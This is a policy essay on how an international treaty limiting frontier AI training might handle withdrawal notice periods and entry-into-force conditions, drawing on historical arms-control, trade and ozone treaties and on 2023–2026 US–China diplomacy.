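The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), points out that a state using an exit clause does not need the other states' consent. The notice period may therefore be the only protection the remaining parties have.

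Finke bases its length on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre. Members want to be free to train by the time the rival can start. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. The fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. By the same reasoning,

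longest safe notice = rival's construction time − time members take to discover the construction

If members discover the site on the first day, a 12-month build allows 12 months' notice. If discovery takes two months, the same build allows ten months' notice, but if the rival can build in four months, only two months' notice is possible. The table assumes that a member gives notice on the day construction begins.

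| Rival's construction time | Notice period | Rival can start training | Member can start training | Member's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | Month 4 | Month 4 | Level |
| 12 months | 4 months | Month 12 | Month 4 | 8 months ahead |
| 12 months | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | Level |
| 4 months | 12 months | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months behind |

Even four months may be too long under a strict ceiling. Finke assumes a ceiling close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Scher and colleagues would set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 320 H100s could reach in 90 days. A rival could fit those chips into four shipping containers and might have them running within weeks.

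Governments that stay in the agreement want a long notice period. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, China would want enough time to prepare its own facilities. If that took a year, four months' notice would be too short. Negotiators therefore have a reason to shorten the notice period if outsiders can build quickly, and a reason to lengthen it if the remaining members would build slowly.

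Most earlier drafters chose longer periods. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements, and Finke puts four months at the 28th percentile among them. This shows what governments usually accept, though few of those agreements concerned a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### Exit clauses in use

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped replacement tonnage for capital ships (battleships and similar large warships) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The parties also agreed to a building holiday that barred them, with listed exceptions, from starting new capital ships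 for ten years from November 1921. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the holiday to the end of 1936.

The Washington treaty let a party call a conference if its security had changed, and suspend most of its obligations if it was at war. It also required the United States to arrange a meeting on new technology after eight years. But no party could end the treaty before 31 December 1936. After that, it would continue until two years after any party gave notice, and one party's notice would end it for all.

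Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) confirmed that the limits would stay in force for two more years, which left time to negotiate. Japan's ambassador, Hiroshi Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government rejected the fixed ratios between navies. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. In a telegram, the US State Department acknowledged that Japan was doing something it had "a legal right to do".

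The two-year notice period did not produce a replacement treaty that Japan would accept. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. Japan had used the notice period to design ships almost twice the old size limit, and started building the first in November 1937.

Finke's dates for this treaty are inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum duration of about 14 years but puts Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period". The treaty was in force from 17 August 1923 to the end of 1936, a little over 13 years, and Japan gave notice in the twelfth year.

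The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no end date. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, eventually to one site each with 100 launchers and missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) explains that a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and that it had to describe those events. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and that the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, and no court or committee could rule on whether that reason was good enough.

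Russia had tried to deter the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty. In April 2000, its parliament approved START II, a treaty on reducing nuclear warheads. The ratification law, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), entitled Russia to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew anyway, and the day after its withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II, which had never entered into force, no longer bound it.

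North Korea exploited the withdrawal clause of the NPT, which requires three months' notice (Finke's appendix gives six) and a statement of the extraordinary events prompting the withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. It had expelled international inspectors the previous December. Many other parties did not accept the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Drafters of an AI agreement could close this loophole by requiring a full new notice period after any suspended withdrawal and by keeping inspectors in place until the period ends.

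New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and let either party withdraw on three months' notice. It allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in early 2021, shortly before the treaty would have expired. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of violations, although the treaty had no clause for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired in February 2026. A party to an AI agreement could likewise shut out inspectors without formally leaving, so the agreement should specify how the other parties may respond.

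### Easy exit and hard exit

Exit terms differ widely between international agreements, as Huikuri (2023) illustrates. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Parties to the Paris climate agreement had to wait three years before they could give 12 months' notice. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is, or whether outsiders will catch up, risks less by signing an agreement if it can leave within months. Finke adds that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. The evidence on this is mixed. Any party can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice and none has, but the Soviet Union, whose open withdrawal would have alerted its rivals, ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member.

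Making an agreement hard to leave makes its promises more credible, because companies and rival governments can plan on the limit lasting. After Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the waiting period delayed its departure until November 2020, and the next government rejoined within months. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, the three-year wait no longer applied, so leaving took only a year. But in 2017 Trump also said that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement immediately, even though it was still a party. A legal delay is much more effective if inspectors stay in the data centres until it ends.

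Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. The treaty kept Japan from building new battleships for five years after invading Manchuria in 1931. But a battleship took about four years to build, so a two-year wait harmed a navy less than it would harm an AI developer, whose rivals could release several generations of models in that time.

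Drafters could reasonably forbid withdrawal from a standstill of a year or two, since it will end soon anyway. For a longer limit, a better compromise might be to forbid withdrawal for the first year and then require a notice period that matches construction times. If withdrawal were never allowed, the leading countries might never sign, and their rivals would have good reason to doubt a promise to stay for decades.

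### The dispute over MIRI's exit plan

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is very hard to leave. It has unlimited duration, and a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. During those months it must surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under the other parties' supervision. After it withdraws, other countries may take "Protective Actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

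Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, so some governments may want stronger barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's computing clusters, or chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several countries. Countries could also place important data centres in third states, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

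Without such devices, the clause might restrain a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its own chips after deciding to leave, or either one attacking the other to enforce the clause. Kill switches would immediately penalize a country that left, but they would also give each government control over AI services that its main rival's hospitals and companies use every day.

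Supporters of a controlled build-up, in which governments permit more capable models as safety methods improve, object that the agreement has no plan for resuming development. They argue that restricting research and larger models would slow safety work, delaying the results that could justify ending the halt. Some also expect the agreement to collapse before it has lasted for decades.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can end it early if less time proves sufficient. They call relying on AI systems to do the safety research an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be unsafe themselves. Their possible conditions for restarting include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that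 the methods would work for superintelligence. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus, and all parties meet every three years to review it.

The MIRI draft therefore has a procedure for ending the halt but no agreed test for when to use it. Finke's proposal also starts without a test but sets a deadline for writing one. The two designs differ most if Washington and Beijing deadlock, because MIRI's halt then continues, whereas Finke's limit can lapse. Whichever country was behind in AI could use its veto to prolong the halt, and the leading country would know this before signing. Drafters could discourage such a veto by requiring the council to vote at every review on a specific increase in the ceiling and to publish its reasons for any refusal.

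## Who must join, and what brings the agreement into force

A treaty limiting AI training binds nobody until enough governments have ratified it. Its drafters must decide how many ratifications are enough and whether particular countries must be among them. If the treaty takes effect too easily, a few cautious countries may stop training while their rivals continue, but if it needs too many ratifications, one reluctant government can keep it from taking effect.

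### Possible triggers

The simplest trigger for entry into force is a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, including at least three from Council member states, so five countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force. In the year after it opened for signature in September 2024, the EU and more than a dozen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, signed it, but none of them ratified it.

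Drafters who care which countries join can name them, or require a share of the activity that the treaty regulates.

| Treaty | What it needed to start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | 20 states | In force in 1988 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force in 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |
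| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | In force in 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including developed countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005 |
| New START, 2010 | Both parties, by exchanging documents | In force in 2011 |
| Convention on import and export bans, 1927 | 18 states, plus any that a ratifying state named | In force in 1930 for a few |

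Each state added to the list of required ratifiers is another government that can block the treaty. If each of *n* listed states had a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them ratified would be 0.95ⁿ. That is 90% for two states, 18% for the 33 governments that Finke assumes (China and the members of NATO), and 10% for 44. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance can fall as the list grows.

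The Non-Proliferation Treaty started with a small group of nuclear powers. France and China also had nuclear weapons by 1970, but neither joined until 1992.

Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied this way from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But a state can usually end provisional application just by announcing that it won't become a party. Provisional application is good enough for a register of chips, which keeps some value after a country leaves, but it is much less reassuring for a halt to training, because the departing country could start a run the next day.

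### Eleven conditional ratifications

The 1927 convention against import and export bans left the conditions for its entry into force to a meeting in July 1928, which required 18 ratifications by the end of September 1929. The agreement from that meeting (H.M. Stationery Office edition) also let a government make its ratification depend on ratification by countries it chose from a list of 14. The negotiators explained that they had listed countries whose interests depended on one another. They left out some countries with no important bans because they expected those to join anyway.

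Because Congress had a short session that winter, the convention could take effect with 17 ratifications if the American one was late, unless a government that had named the United States objected. The United States ratified in time. Bulgaria attached a different kind of condition, promising to ratify as soon as it had restored a gold currency, but it never ratified.

By the end of 1929, 18 governments had ratified, including Germany, which was nearly two months late. Seven set no conditions: the United States, Britain, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. The other eleven all named Czechoslovakia in their conditions, which a British minister listed in a written answer to Parliament on 9 July 1930 (Hansard, 1930).

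| Ratifying state | Named Poland? | Other countries it named, besides Czechoslovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No | Germany, Hungary, Italy, Switzerland, Yugoslavia |
| Belgium | Yes | Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland |
| Denmark | Yes | Germany |
| France | Yes | Germany, Italy, Switzerland |
| Germany | Yes | Austria, Britain, France, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Romania, Switzerland, United States, Yugoslavia |
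| Hungary | Yes | Austria, Italy, Romania, Switzerland, Yugoslavia |
| Italy | Yes | Austria, Britain, France, Germany, Hungary, Romania, Switzerland, United States, Yugoslavia |
| Luxembourg | Yes | Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland |
| Romania | Yes | Austria, Hungary, Yugoslavia |
| Switzerland | No | Austria, Britain, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy |
| Yugoslavia | Yes | Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania |

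Each condition made sense for the government that set it, because a country that lifted its bans while its neighbours kept theirs would expose its own producers and get nothing in return. The conditions caused trouble because they depended on one another.

When a country refuses, every state that named it drops out. Every state that named one of those then drops out too, and this repeats until a round removes nobody. The ratifications of the remaining states survive.

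If Czechoslovakia ratifies and Poland refuses, the first round removes the nine states that named Poland. Austria and Switzerland are then the only conditional ratifiers left. Both had named Germany, Hungary and Italy, so the second round removes them too, and only the seven unconditional ratifications remain.

If Czechoslovakia alone refuses, all eleven go in the first round.

A refusal by Japan alone would have done the same damage, although only Germany had named Japan. Germany would have dropped out in the first round, the eight states that had named Germany in the second, and Hungary and Romania in the third. A refusal by any one of 13 of the 14 listed countries would have ended all the conditional ratifications. The exception was Turkey, which nobody had named. Denmark had named only three countries, but its ratification depended on all 13.

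### The Paris protocol and what followed

Neither Poland nor Czechoslovakia had ratified by December 1929. Seventeen governments met in Paris and, on 20 December, signed a protocol that brought the convention into force among themselves on 1 January 1930. (Japan's delegate signed subject to approval at home, and UK Parliament's *Protocol to the International Convention for the abolition of Import and Export* dates the Japanese signature to 7 July 1930.) Poland and Czechoslovakia had until 31 May to ratify. If either failed to do so, the governments that had named it would be free starting on 1 July.

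Another clause freed any state that had named in its conditions a country that was no longer a party after 1 July. This put the second round of the calculation into law. A government could avoid being freed this way by giving up its conditions before 20 June.

The date also suited unsure governments, because the six months for abolishing existing bans ended on 1 July as well. Until then, they only had to reduce their bans to a minimum and introduce no new ones. A state whose conditions had not been met could therefore take part for six months and leave without abolishing any bans.

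Poland decided not to ratify. A member of Parliament asked about the decision on 25 June 1930, and the reply in Hansard (1930) lists the same nine states that had made Poland's ratification a condition. Czechoslovakia ratified that same day, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to the list of dates for the H.M. Stationery Office text. Even if it had ratified on time, the nine states' condition would still have been unmet without Poland.

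Ten of the eleven conditional states left on 1 July. Denmark gave up its conditions and stayed. Finland and Sweden had ratified without conditions but had not signed the Paris protocol, so the convention did not bind them either. Only the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Denmark remained bound. Norway had promised in Paris to apply the convention by administrative action until it could ratify, and it ratified in September 1930.

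The protocol let any party leave on 30 June of each year from 1931 to 1934. This right would have ended if 18 countries had ratified without conditions or with their conditions met, but far fewer did. Portugal left in 1931. That December, the British trade minister, Walter Runciman, told Parliament that six parties remained and that Britain had not decided whether to stay (Hansard, 1931). Britain, the United States, Denmark and Norway left in June 1933, and Japan and the Netherlands left a year later.

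The conditions explain why the convention started so small, but not why the last seven parties left, since six of them had never set any and Denmark had dropped its own. The Depression made governments everywhere want to restrict imports, so a convention with 20 members might have lost many of them too. But each of the 20 would have had more to lose by leaving than the actual parties did, because it would have given up freer trade with most of Europe.

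### Forty-four names or two thirds of the market

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a fixed list of states that must join, instead of conditions chosen by each state. An annex names 44 countries that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the last stage of negotiations. All 44 must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. India objected to this clause before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never signed. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, which reduced the number of ratifications among the 44 to 35.

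The signatories nevertheless set up a commission that has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Its stations detected all six North Korean tests. No other country is known to have tested a nuclear weapon from 1999 to 2025. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and any of the nine missing states can prevent that by withholding ratification.

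To come into force, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it limited. Only a country or group with more than a third of that consumption could block this, and the treaty would have achieved little without them. The protocol came into force after about 15 months.

The Montreal Protocol made staying outside expensive by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties within a year, and the rules later extended to exports and to some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The trade rules were only part of the reason, because from 1990 a fund also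 paid developing countries to switch to substitutes.

A threshold based on shares can still give one country a veto, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows. The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the protocol's 55% threshold. After it refused to ratify in 2001, the other countries accounted for 64% and could not reach the threshold without Russia's 17%. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

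### Computing power and chip supply

Most frontier developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) or China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China.

If those shares held for the whole world, with all other countries together having the remaining 10%, the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule would let an AI treaty start without China, because the United States alone would meet the threshold. China's membership would be essential only if the threshold were above 85%. Above 90%, the other countries together could block the treaty even if the United States and China both joined. Drafters would have to set the threshold between 85% and 90%, although the dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI chips and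 new data centres could change the shares within a year. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as countries that must join before the treaty takes effect.

Chip supply depends on different countries: Taiwan through TSMC, the Netherlands through ASML, and South Korea, which has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. These places matter to the treaty even if they train no frontier models. If Dutch or Korean companies kept supplying a country outside the treaty, that country could build up its own capacity.

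Taiwan is the hardest case, because China would not accept its ratification as a separate state. Scher and colleagues point to its position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories. The drafters could avoid putting Taiwan on a list of states by making a signed inspection agreement for those factories one of the conditions for the AI agreement to enter into force.

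### A US–China condition

The draft by Scher and colleagues schedules its review conferences from the date the agreement enters into force, but its closing articles, on revision, duration and withdrawal, don't set the conditions for entry into force. If no other clause does, the default rule would require the consent of every state that negotiated the text. A small country that took part in the negotiations could then block an agreement that both large powers had ratified.

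A better clause would put the limit into effect when the United States and China exchange their ratifications, as the United States and Russia did for New START. Neither would have to stop training before the other. The treaty could let other governments make their ratification conditional only on these two countries ratifying. The strike-out calculation would then never take more than one round, and if a third country refused to join, only that country would drop out.

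Requiring both ratifications would let either country keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere. In the United States, 34 senators could block ratification if all 100 voted, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Governments could limit the damage by starting the preparatory work early. A provisional body could train inspectors and register chips while the limit itself waited for both countries to ratify, just as the test-ban commission set up its stations before its treaty was in force.

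Two parties would be enough only for a short standstill, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up within a couple of years. The drafters could therefore add a second condition with a deadline. For example, the limit might bind the United States and China at once but lapse after 18 months unless the main chip-making countries had joined. The Paris protocol similarly started an agreement early and released its parties if others stayed out. The new condition would be safer than that protocol if the second list of countries were short and no country on it could add other countries to it.

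The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would instead have an international network of AI safety institutes oversee development. "Conditional" refers to the treaty's pause, not its ratification. They list Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having such institutes or similar ones. If those governments started the treaty alone, it could pause American models while Chinese developers continued. China would need an equivalent body, with an equal say in the network, before the treaty could restrain both leading countries.

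### What other countries would be asked to accept

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. Members could keep AI chips, subject to supervision, and would get greater security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Executive Council's members would fund the regular budget, so joining would cost most governments little money.

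By joining, though, they would give up a good deal of control. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even for a French university training in France. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so a country that joined would be accepting future rules it had no vote on. It could ask for a surprise inspection of an American or Chinese site, but the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either power could block inspections of its own sites.

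Governments such as France, Britain and India might refuse these terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and leave the final membership of the agreement's own council to negotiation. More seats would bring in more of these countries but also add vetoes over every change to the compute threshold. One compromise would give other members votes on inspections and budgets while keeping changes to the threshold with a small council.

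### Countries that stay outside

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it, so the parties can influence that state only by changing what it gains from staying out. Scher and colleagues would deny non-parties AI chips and the equipment to make them, and add sanctions if necessary. These measures would be much more effective if China joined, because Huawei is an obvious alternative to the American chip designers for non-parties seeking chips.

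In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and others propose something closer to the Montreal Protocol. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries.

Customs officers could inspect a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but they can't easily tell whether a company used an unlicensed model to design a car or write its software. Services sold over the internet would be even harder to stop. Chip exports are easier to control because chips are physical goods made in a few factories. But an export ban would not affect chips that a non-party already owned, and it would give smugglers a reason to raise their prices and try harder.

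The draft's last resort, military or cyber action against a project that threatens to build superintelligence, also applies to non-parties. Parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression, but a country that never signed could treat a strike on its data centre as an illegal attack and respond with force.

### Building up in stages

If governments are not ready to agree on a limit, they can begin with an agreement that contains none. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research, observation and exchange of information about the ozone layer, but set no timetable for cutting any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. They later replaced this with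 a complete phase-out.

The protocol also made it easier to tighten controls later. Its parties can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries, and the change binds all parties without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

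Some AI proposals follow the same pattern. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves details to later protocols. The convention would reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint international laboratory. It would forbid everyone from development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

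Appendix C of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues presents six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

| Stage | The United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders' declaration; promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; research on verification | First talks with interested governments |
| 2 | Secure lines between officials; yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems; advance notice of large training runs | Voluntary reports in the same format |
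| 3 | Negotiations on a training ban and chip controls; trials of ways to check chip use | Safety commitments and shared research facilities |
| 4 | The full agreement | The full agreement |
| 5 | Work on AI safety and on social problems such as unemployment | The same work |
| 6 | Safe development of superintelligence | The same, with continued safeguards |

Second-stage reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. They would give negotiators much of the information they need to set a limit. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 covers only a small part of that stage, and the governments have not agreed to report training runs.

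Negotiators could also start with separate agreements on narrow subjects. The two 1928 agreements on hides and bones came into force on 1 October 1929, while the main convention on import and export bans was still waiting for Poland and Czechoslovakia. AI negotiators could similarly put a ban on undeclared data centres in its own agreement, separate from the dispute over the compute threshold.

### When the first stage becomes the last

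Critics of this approach worry that governments will take credit for an easy first stage and stop there. Their usual example is the UN climate convention of 1992, which set up reports, meetings and a general aim. The first binding limits on emissions came into force only in 2005, without the United States, and world emissions kept rising. The appendix to the MIRI draft is open to the same criticism because it gives no dates for its stages and no event that would force governments to begin the next one.

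The first stage of an agreement can be worthwhile even if no later stage follows. Governments meant the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to serve until a larger trade organisation was ready. The US Congress never approved that organisation, but governments still cut tariffs under the agreement for decades. This worked because the agreement already contained binding limits on tariffs. A first stage for AI that consisted only of talks would achieve much less on its own.

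The ozone case was also unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes, and measurements over Antarctica gave governments a shared warning. Nobody can count on a comparable warning about AI that comes early enough and convinces both the US and Chinese governments.

Delay is also more harmful in AI than it was for ozone. Almost four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. If algorithms improved threefold each year, training a model to a given capability would take about one-sixtieth as many FLOP by the end of such a period. Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads chips more widely and may encourage secret state facilities. They also argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended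 sequence of stages.

Drafters can write the next step into the first agreement. A notification treaty could require a vote on a specific compute threshold within a year. More ambitiously, it could include a standstill that begins automatically on a set date unless the United States or China objects in writing. Either country could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly instead of letting the talks stall. Governments that would not accept either provision could still use the first stage to register chips and test inspections. That work takes months, and a later limit could not start without it.

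## Why no international limit on frontier AI training has taken effect

The campaign for a limit became widely known through an open letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium.

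In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI but set no limits on it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that month to open a dialogue on AI, and their officials held the first round of talks in May 2024, as Fudan University recounts. Six months later, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

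In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration on AI. That September, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments were not close to reaching such an agreement.

### Beijing in May and the summer's appeals

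After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's official account, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contains no commitment to limit anything. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified one shared worry, the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and concluded that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

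The strongest pressure for a slowdown that summer came from the industry. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as conditional on leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, slowing down or pausing together and being able to check one another. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of seeking government help to protect its own position. The Fudan paper also questions Anthropic's motives, noting that the company had filed for a stock-market listing three days before the report came out and released two new models five days after it.

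On 28 July, AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures. According to Choussat and Khoja, it asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It did not ask for a pause, and the Center for American Progress notes that it left the methods of pacing undefined. A company could therefore endorse it without accepting any particular limit, and a government that wanted to act on it would still have needed to decide what to propose.

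### Two governments answer in September

Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. He wanted AI to advance at a pace people could manage safely, and said he did not want to halt it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the broader call. But Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, so Beijing could easily see the essay as a plan to slow China more than the United States.

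Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). It is unclear how much of his reply was about slowing down, because the question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security (Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*).

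Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", said no country or company could find solutions alone, and named the United Nations as the main channel. He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown on any terms. A harsher editorial in the state-run Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, claimed that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

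Trump was just as dismissive of the warnings, but for different reasons. Mint reports that he told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the United States had to beat China and that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax".

The two governments also disagreed at the UN Security Council that month. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that the American representative opposed global management of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that some major powers wanted to use monopoly to preserve their technological superiority. When Trump received Xi at the White House a few days later, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel, neither of which limits training.

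### Shenzhen and the United Nations

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. Xi told him that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military decisions would not stop a company from training a larger model, and neither would the narrower 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding appeared in the White House's written account of the meeting, but the later one was in no written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the later one would work.

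The United Nations was working on a different problem from limiting frontier AI training. In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while a Russian diplomat quoted in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gave 42. The draft supports a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that China, India and Brazil voted for it.

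The United States objected that Russia's draft UN resolution on AI favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. The full Assembly was due to vote in December, but its resolutions do not bind states, and the reported text sets no limit on training. The vote already held on the draft showed less agreement than in July 2024, when 140 states backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation, as Vedomosti (2026) reports in *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*.

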